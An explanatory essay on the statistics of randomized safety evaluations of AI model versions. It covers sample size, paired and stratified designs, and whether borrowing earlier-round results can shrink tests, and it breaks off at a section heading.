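# Reusing earlier evaluation results to shrink randomized safety tests of new AI model versions

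## What a randomized safety evaluation measures and how many items it needs

In a safety evaluation, an AI model receives prompts or tasks, and a human or automatic scorer judges what it does. Developers and outside evaluators run these tests on each new version of a model, often to find out whether a safeguard works. The safeguard might be an instruction placed before the user's prompt or a further stage of training. A randomized evaluation works like a clinical trial. The evaluator randomly assigns prompts to the model with the safeguard or the model without it, then compares the results.

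The method needs many prompts, because a modest change in behaviour is hard to distinguish from chance variation in a small sample. Most developers have already tested the previous version of the model, and perhaps several versions before that. Clinical trial statisticians have methods for adding results from older studies to a new one so that the new one can be smaller, and a developer could in principle do the same with older evaluations. Proofs and simulations support the trial methods, and researchers have measured reductions in test size from related methods on language models, but no published safety evaluation appears to have combined random assignment with earlier results in this way.

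Suppose a developer has a new version of a chat model and adds a safeguard meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. An evaluator collects such requests, sends each one to the model, and scores the reply 1 if the model helped and 0 if it did not. The new version complies with 20% of the requests without the safeguard and 12% with it, but the evaluator does not know these rates in advance.

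Each request in the example is an item, meaning one prompt or task that a model receives and a grader scores. The score is the outcome. The two conditions are called arms. The treated arm is the new version with the safeguard, and the control arm is the same version without it. A round is one evaluation campaign on one model version. Results from the current round on the new version are the target data, and results from earlier rounds are the source data. The terms "source" and "target" come from transfer learning, the study of how to apply what is learned from one dataset to another. In *Transfer Learning for Meta-analysis Under Covariate Shift* (2026), for instance, the sources are other trial sites and the target is the site whose patients the analyst cares about.

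### Potential outcomes and the treatment effect

Each item has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is its score if it goes to the treated arm, and Y(0) is its score if it goes to the control arm. Statisticians call these outcomes "potential" because an evaluator who sends each item to one arm sees only one of them. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the safeguard's effect on that item. It is −1 if the safeguard turns a harmful reply into a harmless one, 0 if it does not change the score, and +1 if it turns a harmless reply into a harmful one.

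The treatment effect is the average of these differences over the population of items, which equals the average outcome with the safeguard minus the average outcome without it. In the invented example it is 12% − 20%, or −8 percentage points. The effect would be the same whether the safeguard fixed 8% of replies and spoiled none or fixed 11% and spoiled 3%.

The safeguard's effect on any single item can't be observed, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average effect. When chance alone decides which items are tested with the safeguard, the results in each arm are a fair sample of the results all the items would have had under that arm's condition. The difference between the two arm averages is therefore correct on average over the possible assignments. This isn't true of a comparison between the new version with the safeguard and last year's version without it, because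 that difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed between versions.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has randomized tasks this way to study productivity rather than safety. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the trial, in which software developers contributed 246 issues and a coin flip decided for each issue whether the developer could use AI. An evaluator can also give a language model the same item in both arms, which isn't possible with a patient or a programmer. The arithmetic below assumes the simpler design, in which each item goes to only one arm.

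### A fixed bank of items, or all items of the kind

"The population of items" can mean either the bank of prompts the evaluator owns or all the prompts of that kind that people might send, of which the bank is a sample.

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) estimates the new model's plain average result over the question bank itself, treating the result on each question as fixed but unknown. The paper targets the bank because curated test sets often include adversarial and edge cases and need not represent what users ask. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, instead treats the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population", so that the score is evidence about the skill behind the answers.

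*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because its uncertainty includes chance in which questions entered the benchmark. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population, as NIST notes in *New Report*, its summary of the work.

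People who want to know how a safeguard will behave after release are usually interested in the wider population. That target is harder to justify, because a bank of items that specialists wrote to break a model is hardly a random sample from any population. The invented example targets the wider population and assumes that its items are independent draws from it.

### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

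A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n such scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The two arms contain different items, drawn independently, so their variances add. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n ]

Here p₁ is the compliance rate in the treated arm, p₀ is the rate in the control arm, and n is the number of items in each arm. With 326 items per arm, the invented example gives √[(0.1056 + 0.1600)/326] = 0.0285, or 2.85 percentage points. If the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times with fresh items, the estimates would scatter around −8 points, with a typical deviation of a little under 3 points.

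A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the evaluation returns −8 points, the interval runs from −13.6 to −2.4, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect quite uncertain. The 95% describes the procedure's coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value over repeated runs of the evaluation. For a sound 95% interval, that share is about 95%.

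These numbers depend on which items the effect is meant to describe. Suppose the bank holds exactly 652 items and the evaluator assigns half to each arm. If only the effect on those items matters, the variance of the estimate falls by the variance of the item-level effects divided by 652. If the safeguard fixes 8% of replies and spoils none, the variance of the item-level effects is 0.08 × 0.92, and the standard error drops from 2.85 to 2.65 percentage points. Verifying that the safeguard spoils none would require seeing both potential outcomes of each item, so analysts commonly report the larger standard error.

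Confidence intervals in AI evaluation are often too narrow because the standard error is underestimated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. With errors of that size, a nominal 95% interval would contain the truth only about 57 to 76% of the time. One common cause is ignoring how questions are grouped. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about the same passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Similarly, if a safety test includes twenty paraphrases of each harmful request, the evaluator cannot count them as twenty independent items.

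### The number of items

An evaluator who tests at the 5% level declares an effect when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the safeguard does nothing, chance alone will still produce such a result 5% of the time. Power is the probability of declaring an effect when a real one of a given size exists, and evaluators commonly aim for 80%.

The sample size follows from putting the two requirements together. Estimates scatter around the true effect in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies beyond a point 0.84 standard errors short of its centre. For 80% of estimates to clear the 1.96 threshold, the true effect must therefore sit 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Writing d for the effect, setting d equal in size to 2.80 × SE, squaring and solving for n gives

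n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) ] / d²

The squared term is 7.85 before rounding. For the invented example, 7.85 × 0.2656 / 0.08² gives 326 items per arm, or about 650 in total. With that many items, one evaluation in five would still miss the effect. Reducing that to one in ten takes 437 items per arm.

Because d is squared in the denominator, detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many items. The rates below are all invented.

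| Control rate | Treated rate | Effect (points) | Items per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | −8 | 326 |
| 20% | 16% | −4 | 1,445 |
| 20% | 18% | −2 | 6,036 |
| 5% | 2.5% | −2.5 | 903 |
| 1% | 0.5% | −0.5 | 4,671 |

The bottom two rows show that when failures are rare, detecting even a halving of the failure rate takes many items. At a control rate of 1%, the evaluator needs about 4,700 items per arm, which would yield only about 47 failures in the control arm and 23 in the treated arm. All the evidence comes from those 70 failures, which also limits what any statistical adjustment can add. For a safeguard that halves a rare failure rate, the number of items needed per arm is approximately 47 divided by the control rate.

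Published failure rates are in this range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of clearly harmful single-turn requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 99.53% on the company's consumer site, which uses one. The card's comparison is not a randomized trial, but the rates are useful for planning. A randomized comparison would need fewer than 200 items per arm to detect a drop in failures from 5.33% to 0.47%. Detecting the effect of a further safeguard that halved the remaining 0.47% would require about 10,000 items per arm.

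### Why items can be expensive

For many tests, none of this matters much. A prompt costs a fraction of a cent and another model grades the reply, so the evaluator should simply run more items. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), an automated run of 108 simulated conversations cost $0.17, including scoring.

The same paper estimates that two human graders would cost $1,080 for those 108 conversations, or $10 per conversation, assuming each grader spends 15 minutes on each one at $20 an hour. At this rate, the invented example would cost about $6,500 to grade, and the comparison of 1% with 0.5% about $93,000. Specialists charge more than $20 an hour and may need longer. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of professional work tasks, experts took over an hour on average to grade one comparison. The automated grader built to replace them agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts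 agreed with each other 71% of the time. This makes it a fair substitute for the experts, although they often disagreed among themselves.

Long agent tasks are expensive to run, even before grading. A full run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is $475 per paper, so 652 similar items would cost about $310,000.

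Repeating the same questions can only partly reduce the variance of a score. Miller splits that variance into a part that comes from which questions the evaluator drew and a part that comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. More answers per question reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where scores are yes-or-no and question difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Each extra answer must also be generated and graded.

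Trials with human participants are the most expensive, and even a large one can give an imprecise result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without access to language models. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. The plan assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models. The actual rates were 6.6% (five people) with the internet alone and 5.2% (four people) with language models. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result was compatible with language models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

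One uncontroversial use of earlier rounds is planning the sample size. The sample-size formula depends on rates that the evaluation has yet to measure, and an evaluator who has tested similar versions before can guess them better than Hong and colleagues could. A better guess helps the evaluator decide how many items to use, but it does not reduce the number needed.

A bolder use of earlier results would be to replace some of the new test items. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe methods that use earlier models' responses to estimate a new model's score from fewer items. They also warn that when the new model differs greatly from the old ones, the advantage may shrink until plain random sampling is competitive. These methods mostly estimate a single model's score or rank models, whereas an evaluator testing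 a safeguard wants the difference between two arms on a version that no earlier round has tested. What can the earlier rounds supply in place of new items, and how different can the new version be before their results become misleading?

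## Assigning prompts to arms: pairing, stratification and adaptive balancing

A language model can answer the same prompt with and without the safeguard, so an evaluator often has little reason to split the prompts randomly between the arms. The two answers do not affect each other as long as each starts in a fresh conversation.

### Giving both arms the same prompt

In a paired design, every prompt goes to both arms and the evaluator averages the differences D = Y(1) − Y(0). The variance of one difference is

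Var(D) = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) − 2ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) × p₀(1 − p₀) ]

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores across prompts. It is positive when the prompts that get harmful help in one arm tend to get it in the other. The number of prompts for 80% power is then 7.85 × Var(D) / d².

In the invented example, with ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.2656 − 0.1300 = 0.1356. The paired design needs 167 prompts, each run twice, for 334 runs. The unpaired design needs about 650 prompts, each run once. If the correlation were zero, pairing would still halve the number of prompts, because each prompt is used in both arms, but it would not reduce the number of runs.

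With yes-or-no scores, a correlation of 0.5 means about 11% of prompts get harmful help only without the safeguard and about 3% get it only with the safeguard. If those figures were 8% and 0%, the correlation would be 0.74 and 91 prompts would be enough.

The assumed correlation of 0.5 is close to measurements from tests of ability. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. If two scores each have variance V and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2V(1 − ρ), which equals V when ρ is 0.5. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the correlation could differ for harmful requests, and it could well be higher because both arms use the same underlying model.

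The correlation can also be lower. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six small open models on 1,497 shared multiple-choice questions. The standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0128 with pairing and about 0.016 without it, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.35. At that correlation, the invented example would need 215 prompts and 430 runs.

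Miller also recommends paired analysis, but the worked example with a correlation of 0.5 contains an arithmetic error. If two scores each have variance 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, the variance of their difference is 1/12, not the 1/9 Miller gives. Pairing therefore halves the variance in this example instead of cutting it by a third. Miller's advice that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions is based on the 1/9 figure. With 1/12, detecting a 3-point difference takes 727 questions instead of 969.

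Collecting several answers to each prompt can make a paired comparison more precise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison and by 8 points in a paired one. Averaging many answers per problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. But every extra answer requires another run. With R runs in total and K answers per prompt in each arm, the variance of the estimated effect is 2(Kω² + σ²)/R, where ω² is the variance between prompts in the true difference and σ² is the variance between a model's answers to the same prompt, summed over the two arms. For a fixed R, this is smallest when K is 1. Repeated answers therefore make sense when prompts are scarcer than runs; otherwise, using the runs on new prompts gives a more precise estimate.

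Pairing does not remove the problem of related prompts, because the differences for paraphrases of one request tend to move together. Miller's remedy is to add up the deviations within each group of related questions before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ over groups ( Σ within the group (D − average D) )² ]

The correction varies a lot between tests. Miller found that it raised the standard error of single-model scores by 10% on one reading test and by 88% on a test with the same maths questions in several languages. Resampling can give a similar correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases, and the software library *evalci* (2026) does the same for repeated answers to one question. That paper also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A sound procedure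 should find no effect there, so this is an easy check to run before comparing the real arms.

An evaluator who tests several safeguards on the same prompts must also account for the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes's six models formed 15 pairs. Five pairs differed significantly when tested individually, and three still did after correction for multiple comparisons.

### When each item can go to only one arm

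Pairing fails when the first run changes the second or makes it impossible. In live traffic, for example, a developer could secretly generate two replies to a user's message, but the user reads and answers only one, so the conversation continues in only one arm.

People also remember earlier tasks, so the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could not have repeated the same tasks as if for the first time. Similarly, a tester who finds a successful attack on the unprotected version of a model will try it on the protected one. Randomizing the order helps only if practice carries over equally in both directions, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

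Some tasks can be run only once. In METR's productivity trial, once a developer had fixed a software issue, nobody could fix it again under the other condition. An agent that edits a shared database or sends an email changes the environment for the next run, and restoring that environment can be difficult or impossible.

In all these cases the evaluator must choose one arm for each item, and should do so at random. The clinical methods for borrowing earlier results start from the same situation. *Incorporating external data for analyzing randomized clinical trials* (Gu, Liu and Ma, 2024) names online A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of a product, as another setting for randomization.

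### Four ways to randomize

Simple randomization assigns each prompt to an arm by flipping a fair coin. It is correct on average, but any single assignment can be lopsided. Eight prompts split evenly between two arms only 27% of the time. More seriously, the prompts that most often elicit harmful help may land mainly in one arm.

Stratified block randomization prevents this for characteristics the evaluator knows beforehand. The evaluator sorts the prompts into strata, such as harm categories, and divides each stratum into blocks of, say, four. The evaluator then randomly assigns two prompts from each block to each arm. If all the prompts are available at the start, the evaluator can skip the blocks and randomly assign half of each stratum to each arm.

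Efron's biased coin suits items that arrive one at a time, such as user requests. If both arms have the same number of items in the new item's stratum, each arm is equally likely to receive it. If one arm has fewer, it receives the item with a higher probability, such as 3/4. This makes large imbalances unlikely while keeping assignments unpredictable.

Minimization, which Pocock and Simon proposed in 1975, lets evaluators balance many characteristics at once. It balances each characteristic separately because crossing them all would produce too many strata. *Validity of tests for time-to-event endpoints* (2022) describes it as an earlier deterministic rule with a random element added to every allocation.

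The table shows how eight invented requests, which differ in topic (fraud or hacking) and length (short or long), are assigned to arms. For each new request, the evaluator counts the earlier requests in each arm that share its topic, counts those that share its length, and adds the two numbers. The evaluator then assigns the request to the arm with the lower total with probability 0.8, or flips a fair coin if the totals are tied. In this run, every request without a tie happened to go to the arm with the lower total.

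| Request | Topic | Length | Treated total | Control total | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fraud | short | 0 | 0 | treated (coin) |
| 2 | hacking | short | 1 | 0 | control |
| 3 | fraud | long | 1 | 0 | control |
| 4 | hacking | long | 0 | 2 | treated |
| 5 | fraud | short | 2 | 2 | treated (coin) |
| 6 | fraud | long | 3 | 2 | control |
| 7 | hacking | short | 3 | 2 | control |
| 8 | hacking | long | 2 | 4 | treated |

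For example, request 6 shares its topic with requests 1 and 5 in the treated arm and request 3 in the control arm. It shares its length with request 4 in the treated arm and request 3 in the control arm. That makes 3 matches in the treated arm and 2 in the control arm, so the rule favours the control arm.

Each arm ends up with four requests: two fraud and two hacking, of which two are short and two are long. But both short fraud requests are in the treated arm and both long fraud requests are in the control arm. If short fraud requests are unusually effective, the comparison is off even though the totals match. Larger samples do not remove this imbalance. Hu and Zhang (2020) proved in *On the Theory of Covariate-Adaptive Designs* that minimization keeps the imbalance on each characteristic bounded, while the imbalance within combinations of characteristics grows with the square root of the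 number of items, as it does with simple coin flips.

Stratified blocks are the natural choice for a fixed bank of prompts. The sequential methods are more useful for live traffic or for human participants who enrol over several months.

### The stratified estimator and its variance

After a stratified test, the evaluator computes the difference between the arms within each stratum and averages these differences, weighting each by its stratum's share of the items:

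estimated effect = Σ wₖ (treated average in stratum k − control average in stratum k)

The stratum weights matter when the share of items assigned to treatment differs between strata. Suppose there are two strata of equal size. In the mild stratum, the model complies with 5% of requests without the safeguard and 3% with it. In the severe stratum, the rates are 35% and 21%. If the evaluator assigns 30% of the mild requests and 70% of the severe ones to the treated arm, the overall compliance rate is 15.6% with the safeguard and 14.0% without it. The safeguard appears to do harm because the treated arm received most of the severe requests. The stratified estimator gives the correct effect of −8 percentage points.

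Tu, Ma and Liu (2023), in *A unified framework for covariate adjustment under stratified randomization*, give the variance of this estimator for large samples. With N items in total and a share π of them treated in every stratum, it is

(1/N) × { Σ wₖ [ vₖ₁/π + vₖ₀/(1 − π) ] + Σ wₖ (τₖ − τ)² }

Here vₖ₁ and vₖ₀ are the variances of scores in the treated and control arms of stratum k, τₖ is the effect in that stratum, and τ is the overall effect. The first sum covers chance variation among items of the same kind. The saving comes from excluding differences in compliance rates between strata from this sum.

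The second sum is needed because the safeguard may work better in some strata than in others. If the evaluator draws items from a wider population, a sample may by chance contain too many items from a stratum where the effect is large. An evaluator who fixes each stratum's share of the sample in advance to match its share of the population can drop this sum.

In the invented example, half the items go to each arm. The average variance within strata is 0.0975 in the treated arm and 0.1375 in the control arm. Dividing each by one half and adding the results gives 0.4700. The effects in the two strata are −2 and −14 points, each 6 points from the overall effect of −8, which adds 0.06² = 0.0036. The total is 0.4736, compared with 0.5312 without strata, so the evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.4736 / 0.08², or about 580 items instead of 650.

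That is a saving of only 11%, even though compliance is seven times as common in one stratum as in the other. Knowing that a request has a 35% chance of success still leaves most of the uncertainty about whether it will succeed. To save more, the evaluator needs information that predicts the results of individual requests.

### Standard errors that match the design

Blocks make assignments depend on one another. If the first two items in a block of four went to the treated arm and the third to control, the fourth must go to control. The biased coin creates a weaker dependence of the same kind. As a result, the arms resemble each other more closely than they would under independent coin flips, and the estimated effect varies less between runs. The ordinary two-sample standard error does not account for this, so it is too large and the test misses real effects.

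The loss of power can be severe. In *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization*, Bugni, Canay and Shaikh (2017) simulated experiments that used stratified block randomization to assign 200 units in four strata. The ordinary t-test should have rejected a true null hypothesis in 5% of runs but rejected it in only 0.02%. It detected a real effect in 25% of runs, compared with 86% for the same test with a corrected standard error.

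In that simulation, the characteristic used to form the strata explained about 80% of the variance in the outcome, far more than harm categories explain in the invented example. With the example's harm categories, the ordinary test would declare a false effect 3.8% of the time instead of 5%, and its power with 580 items would be about 77% instead of 80%. Using the ordinary test would lose roughly the power that stratification gained, but the evaluation would still be usable.

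One remedy is to use the formula above to estimate the variance from the data. Another is to regress the score on an indicator for treatment plus a separate baseline for each stratum. Bugni and colleagues proved that the usual robust standard error from this regression is correct in large samples when half the items in each stratum are treated. With other splits, the standard error is generally too large. In one simulation with 70% of units treated, the test rejected a true null only 1.65% of the time. They also provide a correction.

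The analyst can also use a permutation test, repeatedly shuffling the arm labels within each stratum and checking how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large as the real one. When prompts are assigned in stratified blocks, this test is exact even in small samples for the hypothesis that the safeguard changes no item's score.

The usual formulas can also produce too many false positives. *Inference under covariate-adaptive randomization* (2019), a sequel by the same three economists, shows that this can happen with the usual robust standard errors for some other regression estimators. Minimization needs particular care because each assignment depends on earlier items in other strata. *Inference on Average Treatment Effect under Minimization and Other Covariate-Adaptive Randomization Methods* (2020) reports that conventional analysis may be invalid after minimization and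 derives a method that is valid in large samples.

### Many strata with few items

These results assume a fixed number of strata, each with many items. Stratifying on too many features can break that assumption. Ten harm categories, five languages, three lengths and two styles of attack make 300 combinations, or about two items per stratum in the invented example. With simple coin flips, both items would land in the same arm in half of these strata, leaving no difference to compute. Blocks of two avoid this by sending one item of each pair to each arm. Statisticians call this a matched-pair design. It compares two different items, unlike the paired design for models.

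The point estimate is still sound, but its standard error is too small. When a stratum has only one treated item, that item is the stratum's treated average, so the formula's term for variation within strata is always zero. Chance differences between pairs inflate the term for unequal effects, but this makes up only half the shortfall. More generally, with G items per stratum split equally between the arms and the same effect everywhere, the estimated variance averages about (G − 1)/G of the true variance. With 20 items per stratum, the error hardly matters. With four, a nominal 95% interval covers the true effect about 91% of the time, and with two, about 83%.

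Regression with a separate baseline for each stratum has the same flaw. de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019) showed in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* that using it on matched pairs while treating units as independent gives an expected variance estimate of half the true variance if the treatment effect is constant. So a regression that works well with a few large strata becomes misleading with hundreds of tiny ones. They solve this by clustering standard errors by pair, which in effect treats each pair's difference as a single observation.

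Clustering standard errors by pair tends to overstate uncertainty. Fogarty (2017), in *On mitigating the analytical limitations of finely stratified experiments*, notes that for the effect on the sampled units, the traditional paired variance estimate is too large unless the effect is the same in every pair, and proposes a tighter one. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) describes another approach, which groups neighbouring pairs with similar characteristics. Two such pairs contain two similar treated items and two similar control items, so the analyst can estimate the variation among similar items in the same arm, which is impossible with a single pair. In simulations based on published studies, *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) found that tests designed for matched pairs mostly rejected a true null hypothesis close to 5%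 of the time, and sometimes less often.

Strata that are merely small also cause problems, especially with the biased coin. In Bugni and colleagues' simulations with 200 units in ten strata, some strata had as few as four units. Their corrected two-sample test rejected a true null hypothesis 12.7% of the time, because its formula assumes a balance that the biased coin had not reached in strata that small. The regression with separate baselines and corrected standard errors rejected it 5.7% of the time.

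It is usually better to avoid tiny strata than to correct for them in the analysis. Zhang (2024), in *A Connection Between Covariate Adjustment and Stratified Randomization in Randomized Clinical Trials*, argues that a trial need not stratify on every important characteristic, because regression can adjust for the rest after data collection. The evaluator in the invented example could stratify by a handful of harm categories, then adjust for language, length, style of attack and each prompt's earlier results in the analysis.

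## What an earlier round can lend: outcomes, effects or predictions

An evaluator can reuse results from an earlier round in three ways, which require very different amounts of trust in the old version. The evaluator could add the old control scores to the new control arm as extra data. They could also treat the safeguard's effect on the old version as evidence about its effect on the new one. Or they could use the old results only to predict which prompts are likely to get harmful help, and measure the effect from the new round alone.

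### Adding old controls to the new control arm

In the invented example, suppose the developer tested the old version without a safeguard on 600 requests. In the new round, the evaluator sends 300 requests to the treated arm and only 150 to the control arm, then adds the 600 old results to the control arm. If both versions comply with 20% of requests without the safeguard, and the safeguard cuts the new version's compliance to 12%, increasing the controls from 150 to 750 raises the chance of detecting the effect from 57% to 92%.

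Now suppose that the old version complied with 26% of requests and that the safeguard does nothing, so the new version complies with 20% in both arms. The pooled control rate is

(600 × 26% + 150 × 20%) / 750 = 24.8%

and the useless safeguard appears to cut harm by 4.8 points. The standard error is 2.8 points, so an estimate counts as significant once it passes 5.5 points. Estimates centred on 4.8 do so about 40% of the time, in a test that should make this mistake only 5% of the time. Collecting more old data makes things worse, because the old rate then dominates the control arm while the standard error shrinks. With unlimited old controls, the false-positive rate would be about 74%.

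The error can also hide a real effect. If the old version had complied with only 14% of requests, a safeguard that cuts compliance from 20% to 12% would appear to cut it by 3.2 points, and the chance of detecting the effect would fall from 57% to 29%. But developers try to make each version safer than the last, so the usual danger is that old controls make a safeguard look better than it is.

In a 1976 paper on combining randomized and historical controls, Pocock listed conditions that old controls should meet. They should have received the same treatment as the new controls, in a recent study with the same entry requirements and methods of assessment. Important characteristics should be similarly distributed in both groups, the same organisation should have run both studies with largely the same investigators, and nothing else should suggest that results would differ. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian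 Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, has a similar list, which includes how recent the data are and whether standards of care have changed.

An evaluator can meet most of these conditions by keeping the same prompts, grader and staff. The condition about treatment is harder to meet because the old controls are replies from an earlier version of the model, which the developer has since changed on purpose. Medical devices are a closer parallel than drugs because trial outcomes can vary substantially from one generation of a device to the next, as *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* notes.

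Adjusting for known differences doesn't solve this either. *Improving Treatment Effect Estimation in Trials through Adaptive Borrowing of External Controls* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the usual assumption behind borrowed controls, which is that untreated outcomes follow the same distribution in the old and new data among people with the same recorded characteristics. In medicine, recording more characteristics can make this more plausible. In a safety evaluation, the prompts may already be identical in both rounds, leaving nothing more to match, and the compliance rates still differ.

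### Discounting the old controls

Most methods for borrowing controls are Bayesian. The analyst builds the old controls into a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known before the new round, and then updates it with the new data. The analyst can discount the old controls by widening the prior.

A power prior gives each old item a fixed weight between 0 and 1 by raising the old data's likelihood to that power. The table shows the trade-off between false positives and power in the invented example with 150 new controls and 300 treated items. In the false-positive column, the old version complied with 26% of requests and the safeguard does nothing. In the power column, the old version complied with 20% and the safeguard cuts compliance to 12%.

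| Weight of each old item | 600 old items count as | False positives, old rate 26% | Power, old rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 40% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 24% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 120 | 9% | 77% |
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 57% |

The power prior does not determine which row the evaluator should choose. One way to choose is to state how much control rates tend to change between versions. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The old rate then predicts the new one with a variance of 0.04² plus its own sampling variance, which makes the 600 old controls worth about 85 new ones. No number of old controls can be worth more than 100 new ones, because the uncertainty about the shift remains.

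A meta-analytic predictive prior estimates the size of these shifts from several earlier rounds. It assumes the rounds are exchangeable, which the FDA explains as meaning that seeing the values without their labels would not help anyone guess which value belongs to which label. Successive model versions could easily violate this assumption. Most people shown unlabelled compliance rates of 38%, 32% and 26% would guess that 38% came from the oldest version. An analysis that treats those rates as random draws would centre its prediction for the next version on 32%, but if the trend continued, the rate would be about 20%.

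Other methods base the discount on the data, borrowing more when the old and new controls agree more closely. A robust mixture prior blends the old data with a vague alternative, which gets more weight as the conflict grows. "Test-then-pool" is cruder, because the analyst pools the controls unless a significance test finds a difference between them. But conflict is hard to detect with a small new control arm. In the invented example, a test comparing the 600 old controls with the 150 new ones would miss the 6-point gap in about two runs out of three. An evaluator with enough new controls to detect the gap reliably would have little need for the old ones. Yang and colleagues report that in earlier simulation studies, no single method did well in every scenario once the assumption about old controls failed.

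*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes scoring language models with a Bayesian framework that can reuse earlier evidence "when justified". For yes-or-no scores, this means adding the old successes and failures to the new counts, which is easier than showing that the reuse is justified.

### Why borrowing adds no power under strict error control

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that in many standard settings no method of discounting old results can keep false positives at 5% and still gain power, even when the old and new results agree.

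Their argument is that the old results are fixed numbers by the time the new trial begins, so any rule that combines old and new data is a rule about the new data alone, with the old numbers as constants. For many common designs, there is a most powerful test of the new data at a given false-positive rate, and no rule held to the same rate can have more power, whatever constants it contains. The same reasoning covers methods that adapt the discount, because the adaptation also depends only on the new data and fixed numbers.

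They illustrate this with a trial of 40 children, designed to show that more than 20% respond to a drug. The standard test requires 13 responders, which gives a false-positive rate of 4.3% if the true response rate is 20%. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. Borrowing that result through a power prior, a mixture prior or test-then-pool lowers the requirement to 12 or 11 children, depending on the method. But the false-positive rate rises to 8.8% with a requirement of 12 and to 16% with a requirement of 11. When the analyst tightens each method to bring the rate back under 5%, the requirement returns to 13, the same as without the adult data.

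The result depends on treating the old data as fixed. If the old data were also random and came from the same distribution as the new data, pooling would raise power while keeping the error rate under control. The last column of the table shows this case, where the old and new compliance rates are equal. An evaluator can't know they are equal without measuring the new rate.

The Bayesian reply is that strict control protects against cases nobody believes in. The false-positive rate of a borrowing test depends on the true control rate, and it can approach 100% if that rate is far enough from the old one, as Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, explain. A Bayesian would weight each possible control rate by its plausibility and look at the average:

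average false-positive rate = ∫ α(t) Π(t) dt

Here α(t) is the false-positive rate when the true control rate is t, and Π is the distribution of control rates considered plausible at planning. When Calderazzo and colleagues drew the true control mean from the analysis prior, full borrowing had more power than the ordinary test and the same average false-positive rate.

In the invented example, suppose again that control rates shift by a standard deviation of 4 points between versions. Pooling the old controls at full weight gives an average false-positive rate of about 20%. Allowing for shifts of that size lowers the average to 5% and gives average power of about 70% instead of 57%. The false-positive rate can still exceed 5% in a single case. If the old rate happened to be 26%, for example, it would be about 7%.

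Regulators have some sympathy with this view. The FDA accepts that the usual limit on false positives may not be appropriate when a trial borrows information, and it allows success criteria based on the probability that the drug works. But it asks sponsors to justify the prior in advance and show that they did not select favourable studies. As a compromise, Calderazzo and colleagues suggest letting the analyst borrow freely until the false-positive rate would exceed a chosen cap, such as 7.5% when the ordinary test's rate is 2.5%.

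The averages are only as reliable as the assumed distribution of shifts. I don't expect many developers to know the true distribution, because they have only a handful of versions, each trained differently from the last.

A developer also benefits from a prior that assumes small shifts between rounds, because it makes the developer's safeguard look better established. For these reasons, pooling old controls is the least attractive way to reuse an earlier round.

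### Borrowing the safeguard's effect

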